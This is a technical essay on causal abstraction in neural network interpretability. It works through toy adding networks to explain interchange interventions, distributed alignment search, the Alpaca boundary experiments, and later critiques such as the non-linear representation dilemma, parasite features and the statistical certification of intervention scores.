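A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule for computing its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on that variable change accordingly. A neural network is a causal model with one variable per neuron, and an algorithm is a causal model with far fewer variables.

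An alignment map connects the network L to the simple model H in two steps. It first assigns each variable X of H a group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and ignores any neurons left over. It then gives each group a function that converts the group's activations into a value of X. Together these functions form a translation, usually written τ, from complete states of L to complete states of H. The alignment map also includes a function ω that translates interventions, turning "set these neurons to these activations" into "set X to this value".

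H is a faithful abstraction of L under this map if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

```
τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)
```

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model. Both must produce the same state, which includes the values of the intermediate variables as well as the outputs.

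The map discards detail by dropping some neurons, merging others into a single variable, and treating many activation patterns as the same value. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map is a combination of these three operations. In the Michael Jordan example, a map could drop most of the network, merge the activations at the name into one variable called "sport", and count every pattern that represents basketball as the same value of that variable.

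Some changes to the network have no counterpart in the higher-level description. If a researcher sets the neurons for "sport" to arbitrary values, those values may not correspond to any sport. In practice, researchers therefore use activations that the network produces on another input.

### Swapping one sum for another

In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches the activations of a group of neurons from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The researcher also makes the same swap in the simple model to predict the network's exact output.

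*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits. The simple model computes S = a + b and then S + c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Setting S to 9 in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If a group of neurons plays the role of S, copying its activations from the source run into the base run should therefore change the network's answer from 6 to 12.

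Here are two networks that get every sum right. Each has two hidden neurons, and each outputs h₁ + h₂.

```
Network A:  h₁ = a + b    h₂ = c
Network B:  h₁ = a        h₂ = b + c
```

| Activations copied from the source | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| h₁ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| h₂ | 3 + 6 = 9 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Both | 9 + 6 = 15 | 4 + 11 = 15 |

When h₁ stands for S, network A passes the test and network B fails. When h₂ stands for S, B outputs the predicted 12, but only by coincidence. With the source (4, 5, 0), S is still 9 and the prediction is still 12, but h₂ is now 5 and B outputs 6. No alignment with B's hidden neurons can work, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same activations although S is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. B uses a different algorithm, which adds the last two digits first, and testing it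 on any number of ordinary sums would not reveal this.

The swap also reveals an error that a linear probe would miss. Suppose B had a third neuron, h₃ = a + b, that had no effect on the output. A probe could read S perfectly from h₃, but copying h₃ from the source would leave the answer at 6. Geiger and colleagues prefer interventions to probes because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

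Their own experiment used networks trained to judge how two sentences are logically related, for example sentences like "every baker eats no bread". A classifier built on BERT got 88.5% of a difficult test set right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. Swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, but gave no sign of this algorithm in the LSTM.

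### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely pass on every pair of inputs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network's output is the one the simple model predicts:

```
IIA = (number of pairs where L's output after the swap = H's output after the swap) / (number of pairs)
```

With digits drawn at random from 0 to 9, Network B gets every sum right, but its IIA is 10% if h₁ stands for S and 6.7% if h₂ stands for S. These figures depend on which pairs the researcher tests. Copying h₁ gives the predicted answer whenever the base and the source have the same middle digit, so B would score 100% on a test set of only such pairs. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

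A partial score is hard to interpret on its own. If the output is yes or no, a meaningless alignment may score about 50%. The network's mistakes also lower the score, because a simple model that always gives the correct answer will not predict them. An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose a description holds for 80% of inputs and every swap involving any other input fails. A swap then succeeds only if both inputs come from that 80%, so IIA is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Failures spread evenly over all inputs could also give 64%, but then the description couldn't be trusted for any group of inputs.

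Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction so that researchers can choose how to measure disagreement, which distribution of interventions to use, and how to summarise the results, for example by taking the average. An earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest disagreement instead, which would suit anyone worried about rare but serious failures.

### Distributed alignment search

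So far each variable has had its own neurons. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. In a third adding network, again with S = a + b, both hidden neurons mix S with c:

```
Network C:  h₁ = 0.8·S + 0.6·c    h₂ = −0.6·S + 0.8·c
            output = 1.4·h₁ + 0.2·h₂
```

The base input (1, 2, 3) gives activations of (4.2, 0.6), and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives (10.8, −0.6). The predicted output after the intervention is 12. Copying h₁ from the source to the base produces 15.24 and copying h₂ produces 5.76, so neither neuron passes the test. But the combination 0.8·h₁ − 0.6·h₂ equals S exactly. Changing that combination from 3 to 9, while keeping the perpendicular component fixed, moves the base activations to (9, −3). The output is then 12.6 − 0.6 = 12.

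Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It works as follows.

1. The researcher chooses a simple model, one of its variables, a place in the network (such as the residual stream at one layer and token position), and a number of dimensions k.
2. The search starts with a rotation matrix R, which describes the activations in a new set of perpendicular axes. The first k axes stand for the variable.
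3. The network processes a base and a source, giving activations h_b and h_s at the chosen place.
4. The search replaces the base's first k rotated coordinates with the source's and rotates back. If Rₖ contains the first k rows of R, the new activations are

```
h_new = h_b + Rₖᵀ·(Rₖ·h_s − Rₖ·h_b)
```

5. The network finishes the base run from h_new. The training loss is the cross-entropy between its output and the answer that the simple model gives after the same swap, so it is small when the network puts high probability on that answer.
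6. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

In Network C, the training signal for this pair would be the answer 12. The search uses only the simple model's predictions, without information about the value of S in either run or which neurons carry it. If the simple model is wrong, the search still favors the directions that make that model appear most accurate.

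Trying every possible k for an activation vector with 1,024 numbers would in principle mean running the search 1,024 times. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns how many axes each variable needs. At first the boundary between the swapped and unswapped axes is soft, so axes near it are partly swapped. The boundary sharpens during training until each axis is either swapped completely or not at all.

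### Boundary checks in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They reported being the first to apply this kind of analysis to a large general-purpose language model. They prompted Alpaca to answer yes if a price lay between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four simple models that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish between them.

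| Simple model | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

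The two boundary models score at or above Alpaca's accuracy on the task. A score can exceed task accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces a state that leads to a wrong answer with one that leads to a right answer. On a scale where 0% is the score of a random rotation and 100% is task accuracy, the midpoint model scores 40% and the bracket model 48%. A second reason to reject these two models is that their scores were middling at every location, while the boundary models scored highly at a few locations and near the random-rotation score elsewhere. The boundary checks appeared at about layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and reached the last token later.

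The alignment also carried over to new conditions. The researchers trained it on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then tested it with 2.51 and 5.51, and IIA stayed at about 0.95. IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca used the same mechanism on them and narrowly missed the correct answer.

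Such checks are necessary because the search can find patterns in noise. When Wu and colleagues ran it on a network of the same design with random weights, they found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. They also found directions that made the random network output "dog" and "give" in place of yes and no. But the random network's IIA fell to zero on every check that Alpaca had passed.

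Both boundary models can be right, because the first is a less detailed version of the second. A perfect score would show that a simple model is a correct abstraction of the network, but not that it is the only one. A low score is less conclusive, because the network might store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or it might implement an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

### Finding the location faster

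DAS requires a separate search at each place where a variable might be. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first narrows the candidates by comparing the effects of interventions. For each variable of the simple model, it records how swapping that variable changes the output over many pairs of inputs. For each candidate place in the network, it records how swapping the activations there changes the output probabilities. In the sum example, swapping S raises the answer by 6 on the first pair of inputs and changes it by some other amount on the next. The place that holds S should produce the same series of changes.

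The method then matches the two sets of records by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another that minimizes the total distance moved. Here, the distance between a variable and a place is the squared distance between their records. The result is a table of weights that links each variable to one or more places. The method uses a separate set of pairs to choose how many places to use and how strongly to intervene on them. The search can also run in stages, first over whole layers and then over directions within the best layer.

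Chang and colleagues tested PLOT on three tasks. In hierarchical equality, a small network is given two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. In binary addition, a recurrent network adds two four-bit numbers, and the variables are the carried digits. In the third task, the language model Gemma-2-2B answers multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The table gives the average IIA on new pairs and the running time. "PLOT alone" is the best version for each task under the default settings, and "PLOT, then DAS" uses PLOT to choose the place and DAS to find the directions there.

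| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 0.993 in 4 seconds | not reported | 0.997 in 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | 0.936 in 20 seconds | 0.991 in 15 seconds | 0.991 in 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | 0.861 in 68 minutes | 0.875 in 25 minutes | 0.896 in 510 minutes |

PLOT most clearly saves time when it guides DAS. On the multiple-choice task, the guided search took about a twentieth as long as the unguided search and scored two percentage points lower, which is within the variation between runs. PLOT alone is less impressive on this task, where an existing method that learns a mask over the main directions of variation in the activations reached 0.857 in 15 minutes.

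In the multiple-choice experiment, the simple model has two variables: the position of the correct option and the letter printed beside it. In the only run with reported locations, the guided search placed the position at layer 17 of Gemma and the letter at layer 24, as one would expect if Gemma first finds the correct option and then looks up its letter. Unguided DAS also placed the position at layer 17, but it placed the letter at layer 20.

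Chang and colleagues caution that a high IIA does not establish an abstraction in the strict sense. The formal definition requires a way to translate activations into values of the variable, but their method specifies only which activations to swap. On the equality task, they also score pairs where the swap should change the variable separately from pairs where it should not. An intervention that did nothing would get all of the latter pairs right.

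### Several simple models for one network

A description can also fall short because no single algorithm fits every input. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found a possible case when they tried the sum example on a real transformer. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used DAS at every layer to look for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

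Up to layer 4, they could find the three numbers separately, but at layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, every nontrivial description fitted only partly. Of the pairwise sums, a + b fitted best, probably because attention at the second number can reach the first but not the third.

The total had a perfect IIA at all layers, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. If a subspace carries all the information about the input that later layers use, copying it from the source gives the source's answer, which is what a simple model with the total as its only variable predicts. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, that answer is 15. A perfect score is therefore uninformative when the variable alone determines the output.

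Pîslar and colleagues propose combining the simple models. A combined model has a rule that selects which intermediate variables are active for each input. One input might use a + b and another b + c. If no description fits an input, the rule activates no intermediate variables, and the combined model does not describe the network's internal steps on that input.

This creates a trade-off, because a model that leaves every input unexplained is perfectly faithful but uninformative. The researchers therefore measure both faithfulness (IIA) and strength, the number of inputs that receive a description with internal structure. In the addition task and a Boolean logic task, combined models explained more inputs than single models at every level of faithfulness.

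They take the partial scores as evidence that GPT-2 represents different quantities for different inputs. But the scores would also be partial if the middle layers held a mixture of half-finished sums on every input. A rule for dividing the inputs that was chosen to maximise the score could pick out inputs that passed by chance, so it matters whether the same division holds for new inputs.

### Sorting inputs by whether the description holds

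*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in a four-step method for finding the inputs that a description covers.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count against the description.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph with one point per input. Connect two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted output. If every input in a group connects to every other, the description holds exactly for that group. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so the method grows groups from the ten best-connected inputs and accepts any group with at least 98% of the possible connections.
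4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either properties that people have labelled or features from a sparse autoencoder.

The first test used GPT-2 small, trained to compute (p AND q) OR r, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. Li and colleagues' first simple model was deliberately crude, with the final answer as its only variable. At one place in layer 7, its IIA was about 0.78. Sorting the inputs gave one group in which "p AND q" was false and another in which it was true. Swaps nearly always worked within a group but often failed between groups.

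This is what one would see if that part of the network carried only r. When "p AND q" is false, the answer is r, so r can be mistaken for the answer. If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, a part that carried only r would have an IIA of 0.81, close to the score the researchers found. They then added "p AND q" to the simple model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated that variable into p and q. This recovered the full structure of the computation and ruled out the formula (p OR r) AND (q OR r), which gives the same answer for every input but has different intermediate steps.

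The second test used a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. The prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled the cup. The simple model has one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the description worked well when the relevant statement was among the first three or the last, and badly when it was in the middle. On new inputs selected by a rule based on position alone, the description had an IIA of 90%. On those selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features, it had an IIA of 98%. The earlier study of this task had found the same division by examining each position by hand, so the new method's contribution is to find it automatically.

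In both tests, people chose the task and the hypothesis in advance, and they mostly examined one variable at a time. Li and colleagues expect large, consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact, because the errors in the variables' alignments add up.

The third test was the least successful. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city, separate from its country, continent and time zone. They used a form of DAS that rewards changing the language and penalises changing anything else. IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. When they sorted the inputs, they found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%, while the remaining cities scored very low. They conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

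Even that conclusion may be too strong, because a subspace with no effect on the output would pass any test where the swap should leave the answer unchanged. This includes swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another, and the tests in the logic task's second group, where the answer is always true. Swaps between cities with different languages are more informative, and most of those failed.

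## What a passed test does not show

Network B fails the interchange intervention test because it adds its last two digits first, even though it gets every sum right. But the researcher chooses the alignment map, usually by searching for the one that scores best, and a flexible enough search can make almost any description pass.

### Any network, any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. An alignment map can be any function that turns activations into new coordinates and back without losing information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers put no other limit on the map, every algorithm for a task passes as an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm produces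 on real inputs, as interchange interventions do. It needs five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network give it.
4. The network has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
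5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The researchers show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail, because some models cannot output every token in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare. Network B gives (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) the same activations, which breaks the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

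A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network copies three digits into three neurons, h₁ = a, h₂ = b and h₃ = c, and outputs their sum. Someone proposes that the network first finds the larger of a and b, then adds the smaller one and c to it. This procedure always gives the right answer, but the network never compares two digits. The description still passes the test under the following map.

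1. Give each input an identifying number, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3). The map turns that input's activations into (123, 123, 123). Let the first coordinate stand for "the larger digit". This is a legitimate translation, because anyone who knows the number can work out the larger digit.
2. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (456, 123, 123), which no input produces by itself.
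3. Work out the prediction. The source's larger digit is 5, the base's smaller digit is 1 and its c is 3, so the answer should be 9.
4. Pick activations that no input produces and that make the network output 9, such as (2.5, 3.5, 3). Define the map so that (456, 123, 123) turns back into them.
5. Do the same for every other pair, using new activations each time.

Every swap now gives the predicted answer because the map contains an answer table filled in with the algorithm's predictions. The general proof uses this construction layer by layer. Unused activations are always available, because a list of inputs is countable while the set of activation vectors that lead to any one answer is uncountable.

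The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps by gradient descent. They used reversible neural networks, which can transform activations non-linearly and still be inverted exactly. In the hierarchical equality task with linear maps, IIA for the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, IIA was near its maximum in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

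Sutter and colleagues found a starker result in language models. The task is to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. In untrained Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA. It could also align the algorithm, though less well, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. Presumably the map can supply the right answer during a swap when the unmodified network would have got it wrong.

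In practice, the maps have limits. One description of the equality task, in which the network stores a copy of the first object, stayed near 50% with every type of map. The researchers think the reversible network was too small, because the first object's identity seems to be present in the activations.

### Restricting the map, or testing it on new inputs

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store variables along straight directions or in flat subspaces, which is doubtful for some variables. Sutter and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. If a network stores the variable under test this way, a linear search will miss it and the researcher may reject a true description.

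The restriction also makes it hard to learn how networks encode information, because the test already assumes an answer. There is some indirect evidence for linear encoding. As Pythia-410M learned to pick the right name, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map scored near 100% throughout. The researchers lean towards linear encoding because of this, but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

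Researchers who train probes had the same dispute earlier, because a complex enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network's representations. They proposed penalties for complexity and control tasks with arbitrary labels, but never agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. I see no reason to expect researchers to agree more easily about alignment maps.

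The other reply is to require that the map work on new inputs, since an answer table has no entries for inputs its maker left out. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names absent from its training data, IIA was low. But the same kind of map had done well on new sentences that reused familiar names, even in untrained models. An ordinary held-out test set was therefore not enough, and a researcher has to guess which kind of new input will reveal that a map relies on memorisation.

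This reply also assumes that the network treats the new inputs the same way as the old ones. A description that is true of only some inputs will fail on others, just as a memorised map does. When Li and colleagues tested Gemma, for example, one description held when the relevant statement came early or last in a list but failed when it came in the middle. That failure didn't make the description false for the early and last positions.

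### A swap through a dormant pathway

A simple map that works on new inputs can still mislead. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described how swapping a subspace can give the predicted output by a route that the network does not ordinarily use. The following network shows the effect:

```
h₁ = x    h₂ = 0    h₃ = x
output = 2·h₂ + h₃
```

Neuron h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron h₂ would affect the output but is zero on every input, so it is dormant. The input affects the output only through h₃.

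With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, a researcher can swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two sets of activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0), so the swap moves the base from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer, and the swap also produces the source's answer for every other pair. The swap leaves h₃ unchanged, but the researcher would naturally conclude that the direction carries x to the output.

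Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion because the direction lies partly in the null space, the set of changes that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that good explanations can have the same property. For example, if a layer writes a quantity equally to two neurons and later layers read only the first, the direction in which the layer writes lies partly in the null space, but it is not spurious. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

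The reply seems right that use of the null space doesn't prove a description false. The better evidence in the small network is that the swap gives h₂ a value it never has on a real input. One could look for such values in a trained model, but a swap can also go wrong without producing any.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that join two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal computation. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. A steering direction changes the output predictably, such as from "is" to "are". The alignment map uses differences along the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction, so the network appears to contain a variable that links them.

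Network B can acquire a parasite of this kind if it has the idle third neuron described earlier:

```
h₁ = a    h₂ = b + c    h₃ = a + b
output = h₁ + h₂
```

Copying h₃ alone changes nothing, which correctly counts against the claim that B uses a + b. But let the map be any invertible linear function, and choose the coordinates

```
z₁ = h₃    z₂ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃    z₃ = h₂
```

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the activations are (1, 5, 3) and the new coordinates are (3, 3, 5). The source input (4, 5, 6) has z₁ = 9. Setting the base's z₁ to 9 and converting back gives h₁ = 7, h₂ = 5 and h₃ = 9, so the output is 12, as the description "add a and b first" predicts. The output always equals z₁ + z₂, and z₂ is c, so the swap works for every pair of inputs, including pairs not used to find the map. The map reads a + b from h₃, which B ignores, and writes the change into h₁, which B uses. In this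 example, 7 is even an ordinary value for h₁.

No rotation passes the test in this network. A swap along rotated axes can carry at most half of a difference from one direction to a perpendicular one, whereas a general linear map can carry any amount. Allowing only rotations therefore makes a misleading pass less likely, but still possible. In the dormant-pathway example, the weight of 2 on h₂ made up for the missing half.

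The paper proves that a linear map can always create a parasite if a steering direction exists and the two groups are far enough apart along the discriminative direction, relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasites in real models. They used a rotation followed by a general linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. In Pythia-1B, they found an alignment through which the gender of a singular subject controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. This description is not credible, because the unmodified model continues "The woman next to the counter" with a singular verb.

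In a second case, a passed test could have misled people. A natural hypothesis is that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods includes this variable. Rotations had failed to find it, but the more flexible map succeeded. With "The sum of 27 and 64 is" as the base and 18 plus 11 as the source, a successful swap removes the carry and changes the answer from 91 to 81.

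To see how the alignment worked, the researchers moved prompts to points throughout its two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. Prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In a genuine case, number agreement between subject and verb, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. Deleting the two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions gave an average of 99.12%. The researchers caution that other components may have compensated, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not rely on those two dimensions. They also used the same distinction between carry and no carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no theory of carrying predicts.

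Llama might still have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly. Diagnosing a parasite also depends partly on judgement, because the paper doesn't formally define when two directions are causally independent. One criterion it suggests is that they represent conceptually unrelated properties. This is easy to apply to gender and verb number, but much harder when the researcher doesn't already know which properties a competent model would combine.

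### Several descriptions of one network

Even without a spurious route, more than one description can pass a test. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that candidate explanations could be enumerated. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. They also found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that one algorithm could align with different subspaces of it.

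Some of this variety is harmless. The two boundary descriptions of Alpaca, for example, differ only in detail. The harder cases are descriptions that disagree about which intermediate results the network computes.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask when two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice they allow approximate equivalence, limiting how far any implementation of one interpretation may be from the nearest implementation of the other.

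Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample some. They take two models and change parts that lie outside each one's circuit, which should leave its interpretation alone. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered version than to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with less error. If the two models share an interpretation, neither comparison should win consistently. With two such checks in each of n rounds, and s the number of times a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

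```
congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|
```

It is 1 if the models are closer to their own variants half the time, and 0 if they always are.

The first test used hand-built transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 variants, and models that shared an algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of choosing the right name, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit across GPT-2 sizes and a different one across Pythia sizes.

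The agreement is less independent than it looks, because Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which components to alter. A linear comparison may also miss similarities between representations with more complicated shapes. And the method can indicate that two networks work alike without showing that anyone's account of either is correct. Still, being able to study Pythia-160M in place of a model nearly twenty times as large would be useful.

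The question of equivalence also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If every map is allowed, the 2025 theorem implies that every circuit implements every interpretation, and the question becomes meaningless.

### Scores that depend on how one measures

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, changes everything that is unimportant according to the description and checks that performance is preserved. An interchange intervention instead tests whether changing something supposedly important has the predicted effect on the output.

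Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ carries a + b and h₂ carries c, and the input is (1, 2, 3). The researcher takes h₁ from a random input with the same a + b, such as (2, 1, 9), and h₂ from a random input with the same c, such as (5, 4, 3). Network A, which fits the hypothesis, then has h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 3 and still outputs 6. The original Network B, whose neurons hold a and b + c, has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 7 and outputs 9. In a deeper network, the researcher repeats this backwards through every connection in the hypothesis. The usual score is the share of the model's performance that remains, measured against a baseline with randomly chosen activations.

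This penalizes a hypothesis for each thing it leaves out, so a hypothesis that leaves out nothing gets a perfect score. Under the hypothesis that every neuron depends on the whole input, for example, the only permitted substitute is the same input. Averaging can also hide errors, because a replacement that hurts performance on some inputs may improve it on others.

The result of testing whether a circuit is sufficient can also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that scores for published circuits changed considerably with seemingly minor details, such as whether researchers ablated whole components or the connections between them, and what they replaced the ablated parts with.

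For example, a head outside the circuit might add 4 to the right answer's score on every prompt, while the circuit adds 2 and the leading wrong answer has a score of 3. The right answer wins 6 to 3 if the researcher replaces the head's output with its average, but loses 3 to 2 if the researcher replaces it with zero. Both results are correct, because mean ablation tests which parts distinguish one prompt from another, while zero ablation also tests which parts add the same amount on every prompt.

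The choice of inputs matters at least as much. Friedman and colleagues simplified transformers in 2023 by reducing their internal representations to a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters. The simplified models often matched the originals closely on familiar data but less well on harder inputs, such as brackets with a different pattern of nesting. Sometimes only the original coped with the new inputs, and sometimes only the simplified model did. Reducing dimensions can cause a mismatch because it drops directions that hardly vary on familiar inputs, and the network may use those directions on new kinds of input.

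Some uncertainty is just statistical. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an intervention score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. For n randomly chosen tests with scores between 0 and 1, a 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the measured average by at most

```
√(ln(40) / (2n))
```

With 1,000 swaps, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so the difference between a measured IIA of 90% and one of 88% may not be real. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

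That formula assumes the researcher fixes n in advance. People often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes the stated confidence too high. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points, but a refined one cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on suspected failures without biasing the average, by weighting the results. If a type of swap makes up 1% of the target population but half of the sample, each such result gets a weight of 0.02.

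Researchers using this method must state what they are averaging over, which may be its main benefit. Swapping each internal variable with 10% probability tests a weaker claim than swapping each with 50% probability. The original Network B showed that the same alignment can score badly on random pairs and perfectly on selected ones, and researchers could put a narrow interval around either score. An interval also cannot correct for a bad alignment, so the parasite in Network B would get a certified score close to 100%.

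### Whether rivals can all be true

When two descriptions pass equally well, I think whether both are true or the test has failed depends on what each one claims.

The earlier network copies a, b and c into three neurons and outputs their sum. Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives exactly the result that "add a and b first" predicts, and copying h₂ and h₃ together does the same for "add b and c first". Neither test needs a complicated map. Both descriptions are true if they mean only that the output depends on a and b through their sum, or on b and c through theirs, but both are false if they mean that the network computes one partial sum before the other, since it adds all three numbers at once. More swaps of the same kind would not help to choose between the descriptions, because on either reading they are both true or both false.

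For "Find the larger digit first", the map has to do the comparing, because the network never compares two digits. The map can use an answer table, but a short formula also works. Let z₁ be the larger of h₁ and h₂, let z₂ be the smaller one plus h₃, and let z₃ be h₁ − h₂. The output is always z₁ + z₂, so every swap of z₁ gives the predicted answer, even on new inputs. This success is still mostly due to the map. The parasite in Network B needs only a linear map, and the network does compute a + b, but in a neuron that its output doesn't use. The claim that B uses a + b as an intermediate result can be checked by deleting h₃, which should damage B's sums but doesn't.

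The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a version of this argument in 1988. He argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, because one can always pair the system's successive states with those of the automaton. A standard reply, which David Chalmers and others developed, is that a real implementation must also satisfy counterfactuals, so that if the system had been in another state, it would still have continued as the automaton prescribes. Interchange interventions test such counterfactuals. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues suggests that even this requirement is too weak if the pairing can be arbitrary, at least for counterfactuals that come from swapping values between real inputs.

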